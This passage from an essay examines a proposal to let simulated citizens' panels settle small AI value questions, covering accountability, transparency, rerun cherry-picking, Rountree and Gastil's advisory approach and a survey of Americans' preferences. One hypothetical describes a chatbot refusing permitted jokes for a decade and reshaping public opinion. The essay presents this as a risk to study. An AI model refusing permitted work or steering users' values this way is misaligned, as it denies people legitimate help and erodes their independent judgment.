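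If the company publishes a discussion in which a participant with Tom's life story votes to approve the drug, readers may blame Tom for a vote he never cast. He would need the right to disown the simulated participant's statements, and the company would need to say clearly that he took no part.

Small stakes make accountability easier, since a company can apologize to Ana for a bad joke and change the answer. But if one verdict in a hundred is wrong, a million verdicts contain 10,000 mistakes. If most of them hurt the same minority, together they do real harm, even though each may be too slight for anyone to pursue. The company should be accountable for the pattern as well as for individual cases, for instance by publishing how often the simulation disagrees with real panels on questions that affect different groups.

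### Whether people can inspect it

Few people know how a language model produces the words of a simulated participant, while most know from experience how people argue in a group. Leike accepted that this hurts the scheme's legitimacy. To compensate, he relied on published discussions and on panels that anyone could join or rerun. He also suggested automated tools to show readers the passages they would disagree with most, or those closest to their own concerns.

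Readers would need such tools. At the length assumed earlier for estimating costs, ten hours of simulated talk comes to about 90,000 words and would take six hours to read. A million such discussions would take six million hours. For small decisions, a sample may be enough. Three inspectors could read 1,000 randomly chosen discussions in a year. If they found serious faults in 10% of them, the true rate would probably be within about 2 percentage points of that figure.

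A transcript may also not show why a simulated group reached its verdict, because Jang and colleagues' groups usually reached much the same split of opinion whether or not members could read each other's arguments.

People can also misuse the ability to rerun a panel. In the earlier example, 60% of people would allow Ana's joke, yet about 21% of randomly chosen panels of 15 would forbid it. If the company ran ten panels, the chance that at least one would forbid the joke is

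1 − (1 − 0.21)¹⁰ ≈ 0.91.

A company that wanted to forbid the joke could publish that panel's discussion and withhold the others. A critic could do the same to discredit a fair verdict. Rountree and Gastil (2026), who study public deliberation and support some uses of simulation, want organizers to disclose how many times they ran the simulation, the software, training data and prompts they used, and how the results influence any decision. Developers could go further by fixing the number of runs beforehand and publishing all of them.

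Outsiders who rerun a panel on the company's own model will reproduce any bias in that model. Rountree and Gastil point out that many commercial developers have resisted disclosing their training data. Independent groups could run the same question on other companies' models. In Jang and colleagues' reactor test, however, all six models ended with a majority for the option the real panel had rejected.

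Publication also conflicts with privacy. Tom's background text would identify him to anyone who knew him. Removing the personal details would protect him but hide part of what the model used to predict his opinion.

People can have good reason to trust a technology without understanding it. Most patients can't assess a drug trial, but they can know that independent experts examined it and that the drug has worked for others. Leike hoped people would come to trust his scheme in a similar way, through evidence that it worked. That requires outsiders to be able to test the simulation against real panels and publish its failures without the company being able to stop them.

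### Whose values the system imports

Within days of Leike's proposal, an anonymous commenter on The Motte, an online forum for political argument, questioned whether AI could import society's values at all. The commenter argued in *Culture War Roundup for the week of March 13, 2023* (2023) that a society gets its values from religion, myth, art and culture, which have always been inspired by a small number of people. The commenter predicted that AI would now produce much of the culture, including children's stories, textbooks, films and news, and that people would absorb the values in it. Developers would then record these people to find out what society values. The few designers who decided how the AI should behave would therefore be exporting values to everyone else while appearing to import them.

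The undemocratic origin of people's values does not by itself count against Leike's proposal. If it did, elections and real citizens' assemblies would fail too, because they rely on the same values. AI's influence on the culture it learns from is a more serious problem, and new recordings of deliberation cannot fix it once that influence has changed the people being recorded.

Suppose the first simulation wrongly indicates that the public doesn't want ChatGPT to write jokes about nationality. For ten years, ChatGPT refuses to write them and tells millions of users that such jokes are hurtful. By then, most people may agree. A new simulation would correctly show that the public supports the rule, but nobody could tell from the recordings whether people had learned something or just got used to the rule.

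This feedback does not necessarily let a few designers control the result. They would have to know which way their choices push people, and people also listen to friends, churches and rival chatbots. However, rival chatbots may offset the influence less than expected, because Hewitt and colleagues found that six models from several companies changed opinions in very similar ways. Developers could measure the influence by randomly assigning volunteers to use either the ordinary chatbot or one that avoids value questions, then comparing how their opinions change over a year. This experiment would not measure the influence users pass on to others, but it would show whether the direct effect was large.

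Another commenter in the thread largely agreed with the criticism but thought AI systems would end up judging human values whatever anyone thought of the process. The commenter had some sympathy for letting OpenAI's leaders decide, and for avoiding shared decisions about values as far as possible. But the commenter was coming to think that people must propose some process and start testing and debugging it. Otherwise, lobbying by special interests and people's wish to give approved answers might produce something worse than existing democratic institutions.

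That is a good reason to run trials, but debugging requires a way to recognize bugs. Developers can use a real panel to check whether a simulated one has misjudged what people think now, but not whether the chatbot has changed what everyone thinks, because the real panel's members have been using it too. Recordings from before the chatbot's release would help, because developers could publish each later change in the public's views and invite people to ask what caused it.

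Leike's restriction of the simulation to small decisions strengthens this objection. Culture consists largely of small things, such as which jokes people hear and how children's stories end. Millions of consistent answers about jokes might change what a generation finds funny, which one ruling on a drug would not do. People would still make the decisions that everyone notices, but the simulation would make many that shape people's views without their noticing.

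### Advice instead of verdicts

Rountree and Gastil would restrict simulations by role as well as by importance. They want simulations to help people deliberate but not to make the decisions for them. In their view, fully replacing human deliberation would be undemocratic because people would be expected to defer blindly to a computer.

Rountree and Gastil had GPT-4o invent people with a stake in school mental health care, including a counselor, a student and a parent worried about privacy, and write a discussion among them. The characters raised different concerns, such as unequal access to therapy and what a school should tell parents. The researchers admit that the conversation was tidier than human talk, and they leave open whether such characters can reach good judgments. Some uses don't require the characters to judge well. A trainee facilitator could interrupt a simulated argument,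 see how the characters react, and try again with the same group. During an epidemic, a health official could get a simulated discussion of travel restrictions within minutes and send a short summary to the affected communities, giving them something concrete to correct within the first three days.

Rountree and Gastil acknowledge that discussions among AI participants alone will not give citizens the knowledge, confidence and trust that real deliberation can. Mixed groups of people and simulated participants might provide some of these benefits to people who would never get a place on a real panel, although few studies have compared mixed groups with real panels. Rountree and Gastil accept mixed groups only when little is at stake, and not as a substitute for involving vulnerable or marginalized communities.

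They suggest that local governments and other organizations short of money could use simulations in place of advisory mini-publics, which fits poorly with their other suggestions. If a council replaces its only citizens' panel with a transcript, the simulation no longer supports those citizens' judgment, even if officials still make the final decision.

Under Rountree and Gastil's approach, Ana's button would still start a simulated discussion, but it would produce arguments and possible compromises for people to consider. Three citizens chosen by lot could each spend ten minutes on a summary and then vote. A million objections would take 500,000 hours and cost $5 million in wages at $10 an hour, or $5 per decision. If each citizen served for two full-time weeks, 6,250 people would take part. They could explain their votes, and each would gain some practice in judging other people's disputes.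 But ten minutes leaves no time to investigate or talk, so the summary would strongly influence them, and they might never learn of an argument the simulation had missed.

### A survey of what Americans would accept

In *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, Landgrebe, Barnes and Hobbhahn (2023) asked 1,000 Americans how powerful AI systems should choose their values. Participants considered an AI as a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot employee. In each case, a company had built a system that was smarter than people, neither good nor evil, and very skilled at carrying out the intent of its instructions. In one version of the questions, the researchers asked what those instructions should be, and in the other, they asked how much participants would trust an AI that followed them.

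The researchers tested the descriptions by asking people for examples of what each AI could and could not do. People's answers in the first four trials showed that they had misunderstood, so the researchers rewrote the descriptions until a fifth trial went well. They ran the survey before ChatGPT's release. *Aligned with who*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, ranks the five instructions by how much participants liked them.

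| Rank | Instruction for the AI |
|---|---|
| 1 | Consider many outcomes and do what it believes is best for society |
| 2 (tied) | Ask a wide range of people what they prefer |
| 2 (tied) | Do what its users would do if they had a very long time to think |
| 4 | Follow the values of its users |
| 5 | Follow whatever the company wants |

The company's wishes did especially badly on trust. Users' own values did well for the assistant and the robot but not for the government adviser, perhaps because a law affects people who never chose the adviser. Landgrebe and colleagues concluded that people may be open to reflection procedures (processes for working out better values) instead of a fixed set of present values.

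The survey supports Leike's complaint about companies making these decisions alone, but none of its options was a simulated panel. The closest two were asking a wide range of people, which involves real participants, and predicting what users would do after long thought, which involves only the users. The most popular instruction needs no public. It is hard to dislike because it leaves "best for society" undefined, so people on opposite sides of the abortion debate could both expect the AI to agree with them. The survey also described the AI as following its instructions well, which removed most doubts about fidelity.

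The team's earlier surveys suggest that such expectations matter. According to *Aligned with who*, participants expected every method of settling moral disagreements, from democracy to debates between experts, to arrive at their own current view. When told to assume the opposite result on abortion, they still thought most of the methods would produce good policy. This is encouraging because authority matters most to those who disagree with the result. But they did not think so when smart, benevolent AIs made the decisions instead of humans. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 ranking, and *Aligned with who* suggests the difference could come from the question's setting, a world in which AIs make all the decisions, or from noise. Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022) also found that support weakened when the people deciding held moral or political beliefs opposed to the participant's.

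A more direct test of authority would show people a verdict they dislike, along with the reasons for it. Researchers would randomly assign each person to be told that the verdict came from a real panel, a simulated panel, or the company's employees. They could avoid deceiving anyone by using only questions on which all three had reached the same verdict. They would then ask whether the company should follow the verdict anyway. Leike's proposal depends on people accepting the simulated panel's verdict more readily than the employees', while Rountree and Gastil's position predicts that people will accept the real panel's verdict most readily.
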